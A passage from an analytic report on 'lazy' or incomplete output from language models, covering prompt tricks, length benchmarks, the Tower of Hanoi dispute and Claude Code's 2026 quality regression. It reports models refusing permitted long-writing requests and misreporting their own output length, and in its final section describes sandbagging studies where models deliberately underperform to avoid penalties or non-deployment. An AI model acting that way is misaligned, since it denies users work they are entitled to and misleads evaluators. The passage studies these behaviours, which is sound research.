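| GPT-4o mini | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.7% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o gained most from the moderate urgency level, which contains a plain request for careful work. The two GPT-4.1 models gained almost nothing. Some gains depended on the rest of the prompt. Extreme urgency alone raised GPT-4o mini's score from 73.8 to 82.9 percent, or 15 more problems solved. But when the prompt combined moderate urgency with an expert role and a demand for JSON output, the model scored 73.2 percent, slightly below its score with no additions.

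The fifth model, o3-mini, scored 59.8 percent with nothing added to the prompt and at least 77 percent under every other combination, including those that added only a role. It is more likely that the software failed to extract working code from many of the replies to the plain prompts than that a job title made the model so much better at programming. If this extraction problem affected the other models too, it could explain part of their gain from urgency.

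None of these experiments measures how a deadline alone affects the quality of the work. The extreme prompt in Jadhav and colleagues' study combines an emergency with the fear of losing a job, and the hurry prompts include an instruction to work quickly. A cleaner test would have a model write long programs, with either "I need this by 5 p.m." or "I need this by next month" in the prompt, and count the missing functions.

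### Open-ended writing

A defender of EmotionPrompt can reply that most of the negative results come from questions with short, fixed answers. Emotional appeals might still improve essays, advice or poems, where a model's responses can vary more in length and quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that effects in open-ended writing could be larger than those they found.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 30 questions with and without an emotional appeal, and 106 people rated both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The appeals raised the ratings by an average of 10.9 percent, which would be about 0.4 points if the plain answers averaged 3.5. The answers to the emotional prompts did worse on only two questions.

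With so many raters, the scores for those 60 answers are fairly precise, but one pair of answers to each of 30 questions is a small sample of what GPT-4 might write. Only five of the questions were creative or generative tasks, such as writing a poem or a summary. Ten came from a benchmark designed to provoke false answers, and 15 were meant to draw out biased ones. The top mark for performance required illustrative examples, so the scale rewarded detail as well as quality. In one of the two failures, the answer to the plain prompt was fuller and ended with a summary, while the answer to the emotional prompt only listed the main points.

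Emotional appeals can also make answers much less informative, as Li and colleagues found with one of two models on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. Two trained models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The emotional sentences raised ChatGPT's share of informative answers from 53 percent to an average of 68 percent. They reduced Vicuna's share from 32 percent to 5 percent, while the share of its answers judged true rose from 77 to 82 percent. An answer with almost no information is unlikely to be false, so measuring truthfulness alone would have made Vicuna's results look like an improvement.

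The strongest evidence for emotional appeals comes from Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, where model judges clearly preferred entries written after a passage about the contest's importance. But that passage also asked directly for good work, and nobody has shown that the emotional part adds anything to the request. Aider's combined prompt, which included an appeal to trauma, lowered GPT-4 Turbo's coding scores. A user with unfinished code therefore has better reason to ask for every function in full than to make up a personal hardship.

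## Long answers that stop short

When people ask for long essays, reports or lists, the reply often ends well before the requested length, as it does with long programs. A short essay can look finished, because it may have a proper conclusion and no placeholder to mark what is missing. Testers can still measure the shortfall by asking for a set number of words and counting the words in the reply.

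### Word targets from 16 to 8,192

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models this way. It used 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 documents to summarise. It combined each task with ten length targets, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). Each target had three versions, asking for a reply of exactly, at most or at least that length. This made 10,800 requests per model.

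The deviation d is the number of words written minus the target, divided by the target. For the "equal to" wording, a reply that is too short scores 100 × e^(5d) and one that is too long scores 100 × e^(−2d). A reply 10 percent short scores 61, one 10 percent long scores 82, and one at half the target length scores 8. The formula penalises short replies more because users can cut extra text more easily than they can supply missing text.

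Only three models averaged 60 or more with the "equal to" wording, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged 75.4. Most did much worse on long targets than on short ones. The published deviations imply these average lengths for English replies:

| Model | Target 1,024 | Target 2,048 | Target 4,096 | Target 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 950 | 1,110 | 1,020 | 980 |
| o3-mini | 1,080 | 2,190 | 4,260 | 1,640 |
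| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 890 | 1,580 | 2,620 | 4,260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,540 | 2,810 | 4,790 | 6,800 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words whether the target was 1,024 or 8,192. Its output limit of 16,384 tokens allows roughly 12,000 English words, so it did not cut these replies short.

Nine of the 26 models could not have reached the longest target, 8,192 words, in English. That many English words take about 11,000 tokens, and these models could return at most 8,192 tokens, so even their longest possible English replies would have been about 25 percent short. The larger Qwen3 model came close to that maximum in its thinking mode, at 28 percent short. DeepSeek-R1 had the same token limit but was 89 percent short, so the limit explains little of its result.

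In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked models for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as a model's limit allowed if that was less. Claude and Qwen models met the target in the longest tenth of their replies. For Claude, the target was the full 32,768 words, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote only about half the length requested when asked for 8,192 words. The models tested all date from May 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current ones.

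### Refusals and partial attempts

Some replies were short because the model declined the request. Zhang and colleagues call this a lazy strategy and describe two patterns. In a direct refusal, the model writes almost nothing that the user asked for. One reply from o3-mini read, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In a refusal with attempt, the model writes that it can't provide the full length, then gives something shorter, such as an outline or the opening of a story.

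Both patterns were negligible for targets up to 1,024 words. At 4,096 words, they made up less than 5 percent of most models' replies, and at 8,192 words they averaged more than 10 percent across all models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini each declined nearly half of the 8,192-word requests. Most of o1-mini's refusals included a partial attempt, while o3-mini usually refused outright.

The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". They classed a reply containing one of these as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words and as a refusal with attempt if it was longer. This rule counts a long story in which a character says "I'm sorry" as a refusal with attempt, and a third of the tasks were creative writing. The search also misses replies that end early without comment. Those must be common, because 15 of the 26 models averaged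 no more than half of the 8,192-word target, and a refusal rate of around 10 percent is far too low to explain that shortfall.

For o3-mini, however, refusals account for most of the shortfall. Its replies to the 8,192-word requests were about 64 percent short on average across both languages, and a direct refusal counts as almost 100 percent short. Yet the model could write close to that length, because when the request was for "at least" 8,192 words, its average shortfall was only 12 percent. The new wording gave no information about the content, so the earlier shortfall is a clear case of low effort. The model may have been more likely to decline an exact count than a minimum. The same change hardly affected GPT-4o, whose replies were still 83 percent short.

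Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training accidentally taught OpenAI's models to refuse very long requests. They also tested four base models, which have had no instruction training, by including examples in the prompt. These models averaged only 570 to 1,090 words for an 8,192-word target, and some replies contained refusals. The researchers conclude that the problem starts in the first stage of training. But the examples could have encouraged short replies, and the models' training text from the web may include refusals by earlier chatbots.

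Models are also bad at estimating how much they have written. When the researchers asked for a word count at the end of each reply, models tended to overstate the length of replies that fell short of long targets. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number the user had requested even when it had written far less. A model that can't track the length of its reply may stop early for that reason, even if it could easily write more.

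Outlines helped models get much closer to the requested length. The researchers wrote outlines by hand for creative tasks and had four models refine them before writing 8,192 words. The models missed that length by 9 to 16 percent on average, compared with 52 to 85 percent in the main test. The comparison is imperfect because the main test included other kinds of task, and an outline gives the model some ideas. But an outline contains only a small part of a text that long, so the models still had to write most of it.

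### 326 words of a requested 1,000

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, set out to measure laziness directly. They used three requests: an explanation of several topics in quantum mechanics, a list of 8 to 10 challenges in AI alignment, and a 1,000-word essay. They ran each request at a temperature of 0, then again at about 0.7 with a system prompt that asked for as much detail and length as possible. They published these word counts:

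| Model and request | Plain request | With the call for detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 |
| GPT-4o, alignment list | 299 | 269 |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 |
| DeepSeek, quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 |
| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 |

The GPT-4o essay looks like a clear case of low effort. The model wrote a third of the requested length, then nearly the full length after an instruction that added no information about the subject. But this was only one essay request, and LIFEBench suggests that the result was unusual. In its tests, GPT-4o averaged about 950 words when the target was 1,024, without being asked for detail.

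Ma and Liu also changed the temperature and the prompt together, so their results can't show how much of the difference came from the instruction. Running the detailed prompt at a temperature of 0 would have separated the two effects. Several replies at 0.7 would have shown whether 988 words was typical.

The researchers scored completeness by how many expected concepts appeared in a reply, based on keywords and possibly on similar phrases, so a passing mention can count as much as a full explanation. GPT-4o's alignment list scored 0.90 although it had only five of the eight items. The essay scored 0.40, but if the request did not name the expected concepts, that score partly measures how closely the model's choice of points matched the researchers'. The published scores cover only the plain replies, so they don't show whether the longer ones filled the gaps.

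The alignment list is the most awkward result, because the prompt asking for detail produced a reply 30 words shorter than the plain prompt did. Ma and Liu interpret this as a bias toward brevity strong enough to override the instruction. On that reading, the second reply counts as evidence of laziness whether it is longer or shorter than the first. A simpler conclusion is that the instruction did not work for this request.

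Ma and Liu's study shows that GPT-4o could omit requested items and fall far short of a word target, but not how often this happened or why. They suggest that training on human ratings has taught models to be concise, but they did not test this.

### Lengths learned in training

A better-tested explanation concerns the examples used in instruction training. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words and found that none could write much more than 2,000. They checked that token limits had not cut off any replies. Beyond 10,000 words, asking for more made the average reply shorter because more models refused. *WritingBench* (2025) found that most models' replies stayed within about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,250 English words.

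Bai and colleagues suspected that models rarely write more than the longest examples in their instruction training. To test this, they trained the base model GLM-4-9B three times on parts of the same set of 180,000 examples, leaving out every example whose reply exceeded a certain length:

| Longest reply kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
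| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets were almost the same size, but the model's longest output doubled, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference. A small share of long examples apparently had a large effect on when the model ended its replies.

The researchers then added 6,000 examples with replies of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models trained on the larger set could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. Another research group confirmed the improvement in LIFEBench, where two of these models scored 22 and 32 points higher at 8,192 words than the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

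Length alone was not enough, however. Bai and colleagues also tried 6,000 long texts from the web and other sources, with instructions that a model had written to fit them, but this did not raise the limit at all. They attribute the failure to messy texts and to instructions unlike those of real users. So the long examples have to resemble the task the model will face.

The method the researchers used to produce their long examples is better evidence that an existing model can write at length. They had GPT-4o plan a text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs one at a time while seeing the earlier ones. This raised GPT-4o's longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000 without changing its weights. Its quality scores hardly changed, although GPT-4o was also the judge.

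The account fits models whose replies level off at a certain length, as GPT-4o's did in LIFEBench. It doesn't fit o3-mini, which wrote over 4,000 words on request but refused to write 8,192. It also doesn't explain Ma and Liu's 326-word essay, since GPT-4o could write 2,000 words.

### Wrong answers about images

*Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses "laziness" for a different problem, in which a model answers a simple question about an image incorrectly but describes the same detail correctly. Its benchmark, LazyBench, has 101 images. In one case, GPT-4V said a man's cap was beige, then gave its real colour when asked to describe it.

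GPT-4o answered 60 percent of the yes/no questions correctly and accurately described 84 percent of the images. Its description was right in three quarters of the cases where its yes/no answer was wrong. Asking it to describe the image before answering raised its yes/no accuracy to 71 percent.

These one-word replies are complete even when they are wrong. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that habitually says "yes" would look lazy. The researchers also chose images that GPT-4V had already failed on, so its score of 29 percent is a poor guide to its usual accuracy.

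### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started an argument about whether models that failed its puzzles had failed to reason or had only failed to write out very long answers. The Apple researchers tested models that produce long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks, arranged by size, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one.

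The solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 disks back on top. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, N disks take 2^N − 1. The table below assumes 10 tokens per move and counts the list twice, because the prompt called for complete lists of moves in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

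| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

The researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 replies per model for each puzzle size. Software checked every move, and an answer failed if any move was wrong. Accuracy fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18 percent of attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at 9 disks.

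At first, the models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles got harder. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test's design. An X user who repeated the experiment had recorded a model writing, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen argued that such a model knows the solution but declines to list it, and that the scoring can't distinguish this from inability.

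Lawsen also asked several models for a short program in Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics and gave no exact score.

### Token limits, short lists and wrong moves

Token limits explain the failures with 13 or more disks, because at 10 tokens per move, even one list of moves would not fit into 64,000 tokens. With 12 disks, one list fits but two do not. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their results. They also dropped versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, after Lawsen pointed out that it can't be solved with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The models had mostly failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

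The limit can't explain failures with 8 to 10 disks, where even two lists need at most about 20,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this in the corrected version of the comment and argues that the models stopped early without being cut off. But those failures look like real errors, because stopping early doesn't produce wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with 10.

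A model can understand the puzzle and still make mistakes. If it gets each move right 99 percent of the time, it will complete 127 moves without a mistake in 28 percent of attempts, 255 moves in 8 percent and 1,023 moves in about 0.003 percent. Accuracy would appear to collapse on longer puzzles even though the model was no worse at any single move. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the first mistake would then come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

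The Lua program shows that the models knew the procedure, which may be why giving them the algorithm did not help. The program is a standard programming exercise that models have probably seen many times in training. It is a perfectly good answer for a user who can run it, but it doesn't show a researcher whether the models could carry out a long procedure themselves without a mistake.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the two explanations by making each answer short. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next few. In ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at 4 disks, often because the copies moved disks back and forth without making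 progress.

Reluctance to write a long list can't explain these failures, since no reply had to contain one. However, finding the next move from a position in the middle of the puzzle may be harder than continuing a list from the start, and a single mistake still ruined the whole attempt. The same researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably solve River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These took up to 200 moves, so a long answer was not enough to make the model fail.

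*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), published that October, supports the same conclusion. It allowed 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and no reply was cut off. The paper argues that token limits were not the main obstacle.

The fall in reasoning length is harder to classify. The models stopped reasoning with most of their tokens unused, which could equally be low effort or a sign that they had no useful way to continue. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar fall when they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the models were not just avoiding a long answer. Without evidence that the same model succeeds when it reasons for longer, we can't tell which explanation is right.

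Some models declined to write out the moves, as the captured reply shows, but one example can't establish how many failures this caused. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies in the requested format, which may have excluded some refusals. In the replies they did analyse, early wrong moves better explain the failures with fewer than 13 disks.

A reply can also be both wrong and incomplete. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the 7-disk puzzle. The model made an illegal move at step 23, continued with more invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at step 63, although the solution takes 127 moves. Someone who checked only the number of moves could have mistaken this failure for low effort.

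## Claude Code's lowered effort setting in 2026

When users of Claude Code complained of declining work in March and April 2026, Anthropic gave a fuller explanation than OpenAI had for GPT-4 Turbo. It traced the reports to three changes in its own software. Developers said that the tool ignored instructions, took poor shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex tasks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, gives these dates and models:

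| Change | Dates | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Deliberate trade-off |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Side effect of a prompt |

### How a default reaches the model

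Anthropic calibrates a model's effort levels by weighing output quality against speed and token use. It chooses one level as Claude Code's default, which applies unless the user picks another. If Anthropic lowers the default, the same model runs at lower effort for everyone who hasn't changed the setting.

Anthropic says the change to Claude Code's default effort setting did not affect the API, which other developers' software uses to call the same models. A benchmark run through the API in March would therefore not have shown the change.

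A model can sometimes do equally good work with less thinking. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, tested one model on a program with eight planted faults and on ten mathematics problems. Each test was run three times at each of low, medium and high effort, and all 18 runs got full marks. High effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the program and a third longer on the problems. Both tasks were small enough for the model to handle at low effort, so the results are weak evidence about long projects. Anthropic's course page, *What does Claude's effort setting control*, lists missed instructions and long work that ends before it is finished as signs of too little effort.

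### From high to medium

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users then reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. It also used fewer tokens, so subscribers could do more before reaching their usage limits. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March.

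Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. That doesn't show they preferred medium, since many may not have noticed the setting or connected it with the quality of the work. The complaints don't show what most users preferred either, since the people who complained were not a representative sample. Anthropic eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and restored the high default.

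Anthropic took longer to restore high effort than its account suggests. According to Claude Code's release notes (Anthropic, 2026), the default returned to high on 7 April for Team, Enterprise and API-key users, and for users on other cloud platforms. Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got it on 22 April. The lower default therefore lasted seven weeks for Max subscribers, not five.

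Many users accused Anthropic of saving computing power without telling them. The release notes announced the change on 4 March, and Anthropic says a message in the program explained it. The company also denied that a shortage of computing power led to the change, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Lower token use would have saved computing power whatever the reason for the change, so the saving doesn't by itself show why Anthropic made it.

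### The reasoning that kept disappearing

Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the rest of the conversation. Suppose the model edits the bank-statement program to subtract refunds from spending because the user's bank lists them separately. On the next turn, it can see both the edit and the reason for it.

Processing a long conversation from the beginning takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of the processed input, called a cache, which expires after a period without activity. On 26 March, the company introduced a change meant to reduce this computation for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Since the cache would have expired by then, Claude Code would delete the older reasoning once, leaving less text to process again, and then return to sending the full history.

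A bug made the deletion happen on every later turn of the session, so each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The model could still see that it had subtracted refunds but no longer why, so it might undo the edit or work through the question again. Anthropic links the bug to the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users had reported. It also believes the deletions kept the cache from working, which would explain complaints that usage limits ran out unusually fast.

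This is low effort only in a loose sense. The model could do better with its notes restored, but the missing notes were information about the task, so restoring them gives the model more help than raising the effort level does.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic says the extra writing made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten the output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls (the model's requests to read or edit a file or run a program) to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail."

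Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression. After the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A model works from its own earlier text, so a 25-word limit may affect the code by cutting out plans and observations that the model would have used later. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

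The 3 percent figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or say whether the drop was in percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only slightly if both models answered the same questions.

The first tests found no loss in performance, but they could have missed a small one. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of tasks without the instruction and 77 percent with it. If the attempts are independent, a tester needs about 2,900 attempts under each prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 500 attempts each, the chance is about one in five. Running the same tasks under both prompts helps, but a small set of evaluations can still easily miss a 3-point loss.

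### Laurenzo's report

The most detailed outside evidence appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing and fault-reporting site, about three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, wrote there that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo had linked to the GitHub account in a LinkedIn post.

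The data came from Ben Vanik's Claude Code logs, and Claude itself wrote the analysis. Vanik published the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. The main measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made. The approximate numbers of edits below follow from the published counts and percentages:

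| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | about 1,200 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | about 14,400 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | about 14,900 |

A programmer who changes code without reading the files around it is more likely to break something, so the fall could well reflect less careful work. Vanik also interrupted the model 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the third period, up from 0.9 in the first.

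However, most of the fall came too early for Anthropic's three changes to explain it. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the default changed. The analysis also estimates the length of the model's reasoning from a data field that closely tracks it. The median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month, and was about 600 after 12 March. Vanik had a Max subscription, so the new default applied to him unless he had chosen another level, but these estimates changed little after it took effect.

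Opus 4.6 itself is one possible cause of the earlier fall. Claude Code began offering it on 5 February, so the good period includes several days before its release, and the analysis does not separate the sessions by model. Opus 4.6 also introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Vanik's workload also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to more than five across ten projects in early March. That change came too late to explain the mid-February fall, but it makes the March figures harder to compare with the earlier ones.

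The baseline is also weak. It has less than a tenth as many edits as either later period, and the ratio fell from 21.8 in its first few days to 6.3 the following week. A release note from 1 April implies that Claude Code had previously required the model to open a file with its reading tool before editing it, so the model must have read some of the files counted as "not recently read" earlier in the session.

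Some of the report's most striking numbers are less reliable. It estimates the equivalent cost of Vanik's usage at $345 in February and $42,121 in March, based on 1,498 and 119,341 requests to the model. But it also lists 5,608 prompts from Vanik in February, and each prompt normally needs at least one request. The February request count is therefore almost certainly too low, which exaggerates the increase.

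Vanik also wrote a script that blocked the model from stopping when its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?" It did so 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and, according to the analysis, never before that date. Vanik built the script in response to such incidents, so the earlier zero may only mean that it wasn't yet running. If the model finished the work after being told to continue, that would be good evidence of low effort, because such an order usually gives the model no information about the solution. The analysis does not report how often this happened.

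### What Anthropic's account leaves open

InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely matched Anthropic's account, although Anthropic had not confirmed every claim. The causes matched less closely. Anthropic confirmed that it had lowered the default effort setting and that some sessions had lost earlier reasoning, but it did not confirm a decline in mid-February.

Laurenzo blamed a change that began hiding the model's reasoning from users in early March, because complaints grew as the change spread. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the change affected only what users could see. The estimates in Laurenzo's report support Cherny on this point, since they show the reasoning getting shorter before the change began.

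Cherny later described a different problem on Hacker News, where he posted as bcherny. He said he had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had requested high effort every time. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, but had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching it off as a temporary fix. One user who tried this reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results.

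Anthropic's account does not mention adaptive thinking. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an unsigned blog post, suggests that the caching bug may have produced the same symptoms. That is possible, but the bug deleted reasoning the model had already written, whereas Cherny described turns in which the model wrote none. The bug would explain those turns only if losing earlier reasoning also led the model to reason less afterwards.

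The omission matters because it bears on whether the model was also at fault. Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the problems came from the software around the models, not the models themselves. This is true of Anthropic's three changes. But if Cherny's suspicion was right, the model sometimes did too little even at a high effort setting, and raising the default would not have fixed that.

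### Why users noticed first

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems. The company thanked users who had sent specific, reproducible examples, which it said made the fixes possible.

Tests before the release had shown a slight loss from the lower default, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The caching bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. A benchmark that runs each task without a break would never have triggered it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

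It is less clear that users were the first to notice the damage from the word limits. Anthropic's evaluations identified it within four days, but only during an investigation that earlier complaints had prompted. Users were also better at noticing a decline than at explaining it, as the theory about hidden reasoning shows.

Anthropic has promised to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality. More of its employees will use the same version as the public, which should make bugs like the one in March easier to find. Better tests alone would not have stopped Anthropic from lowering the default effort setting, because it already knew that doing so would reduce quality somewhat.

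## Telling low effort from inability and from deliberate underperformance

Anthropic traced part of Claude Code's decline by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. Changing the conditions can also help to explain a single poor answer, because the three possible explanations predict different results:

- Inability predicts that the model will fail under all fair conditions.
- Low effort predicts that the missing work will appear after a change that gives no information about the answer.
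- Deliberate underperformance predicts that the quality of the work will depend on what a good result would lead to, and often that the model will conceal this.

### Inability and low effort

A model may fail a test because of how the question is asked, even if it has the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording. Similarly, a base model may be unable to reply in the required format, but a tester who can read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still find the ability.

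Ma and Liu tried a version of this with GPT-4o mini and a puzzle about two trains. They compared the probability the model gave to its own answer with the probability it gave to a solution they had written. The log probability was higher for the model's answer (−32.84) than for theirs (−52.63). The model's answer was already correct, though, so it had no better one to withhold. A longer text also tends to have a lower total probability, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one.

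Requests with many parts make it hard to tell inability from low effort. If a model meets each requirement 90 percent of the time and its lapses are independent, it will meet all ten requirements 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all of ten instructions about 15 percent of the time. Having the model check its reply against the instructions and correct it doubled the success rate. The check supplied no answers, so the recovered parts count as low effort, although occasional lapses could explain the omissions even if the model has no tendency to stop early.

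Forgetting the request is a less likely explanation. Ma and Liu gave models 12 facts and rules, then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text on every turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 correctly when the test stopped after 142 turns, and DeepSeek's model did so after 200. The task was fairly easy because GPT-4o often repeated the facts in its replies. Even so, a model that can do this is unlikely to have forgotten a one-line request for eight items.

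### Changing the consequences

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for deliberate underperformance based on data-analysis questions. In one condition, a note with each question explained that high scores would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43 percent of the questions with this note. After the researchers fine-tuned it on artificial documents teaching that high scores would bring a penalty, the figure rose to 96 percent. If the model were only making little effort, we would not expect a belief about penalties to have such a large effect.

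Some earlier studies are harder to interpret because the prompt asked for wrong answers. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes one in which the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. A model that does so may just be following instructions. The study in which researchers threatened not to deploy a model if it did too well in mathematics is better evidence of deliberate underperformance, because they did not tell it to fail. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematical research, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

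Even if a model's output clearly depends on consequences, this does not prove that the model has an aim. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small Qwen model to stop partway through lists of 8 to 14 items when the system prompt said that nobody would review its replies. When the prompt mentioned a review, the model finished the lists. The researchers had only taught the model to respond to certain phrases, but an outside tester might conclude that it was avoiding work when nobody would check.

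Varying many features of a situation at once can reduce this ambiguity. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how much strategic and non-strategic factors each contribute to unsanctioned behaviour by language models. Strategic factors had a significant effect, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Researchers could use the same design to study unfinished work by varying the stated consequences alongside irrelevant details such as the date.

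A very low score can also be a sign of deliberate underperformance. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 10 or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tries. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them. Psychologists use this principle to detect people who feign memory loss or other impairments. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models that were told to do badly. The models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers, so the method did not detect their underperformance.

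*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a series of scores instead of a single score. The test comes from a simplified mathematical model in which evaluation stops once an agent appears too dangerous, so it may not work as well on real language models.

### The cases compared

| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed | What moved | Did it replicate? | Best-supported explanation |
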